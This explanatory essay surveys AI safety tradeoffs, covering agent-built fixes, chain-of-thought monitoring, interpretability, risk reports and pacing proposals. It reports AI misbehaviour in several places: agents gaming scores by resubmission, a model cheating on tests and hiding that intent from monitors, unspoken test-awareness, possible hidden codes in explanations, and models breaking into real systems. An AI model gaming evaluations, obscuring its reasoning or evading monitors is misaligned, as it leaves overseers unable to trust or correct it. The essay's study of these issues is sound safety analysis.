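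The search itself was cheap. Running a team of five agents for a full 48 hours costs at most $960, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the processors that train the model. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours on an idea, or up to $1,200 per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it scored.

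In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 spent all 60 hours raising that score, while Anthropic had trained the released model to behave well in many other ways too.

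If low-cost fixes like these keep working on frontier models, competitiveness may be the easier demand to meet. The evidence for reliability is much weaker. Agents need a test on which they can measure improvement, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong. For example, if a model misbehaved only when it saw the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows, the agents would have no failing test to improve on. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

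The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, and in most of them an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these cases became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid being caught.

### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Developers also forgo some useful kinds of training for the sake of safety. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could run. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat, so a second model reading that text could catch it.

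Developers can penalize a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the improvement they could get from training on the reasoning so that the reasoning stays informative.

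OpenAI had described other drawbacks of keeping a model's reasoning open to monitoring in September 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning model. To keep that option, it could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users. It didn't want users to read the resulting text, so it showed them a summary instead, and acknowledged that this had disadvantages. It also cited competitive advantage, since rivals could learn from the raw reasoning, so the decision wasn't purely a sacrifice for safety.

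OpenAI loses some performance and some openness under this policy, but nobody has published a figure for the total loss. In return, it gets evidence about what a model is planning, including plans that no test was designed to find. This evidence is better than an average score on test questions, but it is available only when the model plans in writing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

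A developer that avoids training on a model's reasoning can still lose the benefit of monitoring it, because a more capable model has less need to write its reasoning down. Anthropic has seen signs of this in its own models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

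### Interpretability within 18 months

This is one reason Lindsey gives for changing what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. The team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts that people can understand and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026 it had moved most of its effort to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides better monitoring, Anthropic needed people to investigate the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, to learn what the models had been "thinking" and which features of the situation had influenced them.

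Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and it wanted to measure its progress by experiment.

One of the tools that Anthropic now favours turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, $V$, reads a list of numbers $h$ from inside the model under study and writes a description. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible, roughly by minimizing

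$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2.$$

A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. Such unspoken beliefs are hard to detect from behaviour alone, and they greatly affect how far anyone can trust behavioural tests.

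The training rewards accurate reconstruction, though, and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The first copy could hide a code in its text, like the reporters in ARC's 2022 contest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, so this worst case isn't what usually happens. But because it remains possible, a reassuring description can't rule out a hidden plan.

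Lindsey acknowledges that the new tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's team has given up completeness for now in exchange for tools it can use on the models it is about to release. ARC is still aiming for completeness, but the two groups face different deadlines. A company that expects to release several more models within 18 months gets more from an imperfect monitor than from a theory that might be ready later, or never if ARC fails.

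### Safety claims as probabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how reliable the company thinks its models are. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a second model, and considers the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe when people use it for high-stakes work. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also claims that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.

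These claims are about likelihood, but Christiano's standard concerns the worst case. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it does, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has an expected harm of one death. That sounds tolerable for a technology that a billion people use, but a worst-case method would have to rule the event out, or at least leave nobody able to tell a plausible story in which it happens. Such stories usually involve misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

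Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But a model that recognizes tests could undermine both the alignment tests and the reassuring experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

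The company also doesn't rely on the models being aligned. It argues that if they are misaligned in a known way or only in some contexts, its monitoring, restricted access and other precautions will probably prevent a catastrophe. If the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive, it calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

In 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a comparable approach with two lines of defence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The first is to train a model to be aligned, with AI helping people supervise it. The second is to monitor the model and limit what it can access, in case it is hostile anyway. Because very capable AI might arrive soon, they focus on measures that developers could quickly add to their existing ways of building models. This keeps the added cost fairly low and rules out methods that would need a different kind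 of AI.

They also assume that small increases in computing power and research effort will not cause sudden jumps in capability, so developers can try each precaution on a slightly weaker model first and fix what goes wrong. This assumption relaxes the part of Christiano's standard that concerns how the world turns out. Past progress in AI gives it some support, but Soares predicts that it will fail in what he calls a "sharp left turn". The second line of defence keeps part of the worst-case demand because it is meant to work even if training has produced a hostile model, as long as that model can't yet get past the people and systems watching it.

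### Do deployed techniques have room to improve?

The commenter who argued with Christiano under *Returning to ARC* doubted that the companies have much to build on. The commenter also wrote that companies ran their best models in poorly supervised test environments and took weeks to notice that the models were breaking into other companies' systems.

If Christiano is right that developers could push existing methods much harder, these failures reflect the companies' choices more than the limits of the techniques. He also thought a few lines of defence remained before existing systems would pose a significant risk of takeover.

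Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 gives his view some support. The company had a partial fix, training tasks that reward accepting failure, and left it out partly for the sake of usability. But the commenter's main objection still stands, because a technique that would have prevented this year's break-ins might stop working on a model that understands its training much better.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter allowed that adjusting reinforcement learning might be enough if developers went much more slowly and checked their work at each step, but considered the case for this very weak. Christiano was more hopeful about the methods but also feared that developers would use them badly. On both views, whether low-cost methods are good enough depends partly on the pace of development.

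### From a promise to pause to a six-week delay

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

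Anthropic's goals now look rather different. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its paid testing programme combined. Anthropic stated "moderate" confidence that it would meet the goal by 1 January 2027, and met it in October. Such a goal can make a safeguard much better, but it compares the company's search only with attackers the company already knows. Missing a research goal like this also costs a developer far less than keeping a promise to stop training.

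In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

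Amodei's first reason is the familiar one about competitors, but he thinks a company that adopts a costly precaution can get others to follow. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, the first developer to adopt a precaution doesn't have to bear the extra cost alone for long. His evidence is his own experience, though, and his argument probably applies best to precautions that rivals can copy without losing much. He also admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

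In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The company wanted to use the delay to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

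Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead, so Anthropic is accepting a noticeable loss of competitive position.

The delay has a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for this delay and for a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

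| Measure | Median delay estimated by the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

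By this estimate, 42 days without pretraining gives the world two or three extra days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and calls all the waiting-period figures highly uncertain. A waiting period adds more time because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The figures in the table assume that a company keeps to the waiting period throughout that process, which Anthropic hasn't promised to do.

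Still, Anthropic justified its delay as time to improve alignment and security, not as a way to postpone dangerous AI. The delay will have been worthwhile if they improve enough in those six weeks, which a reader can't judge from the length of the delay. Christiano expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if those risks looked significant but subtle, and six weeks is short compared with that.

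Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's group believes that this would take many years of slower development, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so the group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks no company can slow down long enough on its own to make a real difference.

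### Limits for everyone

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers share the burden by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

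This policy applies the coordination argument, but the agreement would be only as strict as its test of adequate safeguards. If companies could pass by reporting average scores on known failures, the limits would slow everyone down without requiring more evidence about rare ones.

The companies would also have to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places, its perplexity is

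$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it quickly on any text.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Christiano expects reinforcement learning to produce models that seek reward and try harder not to get caught. A shared limit that restricted only text prediction could therefore slow the safer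 part of training and leave companies competing on the more dangerous part.
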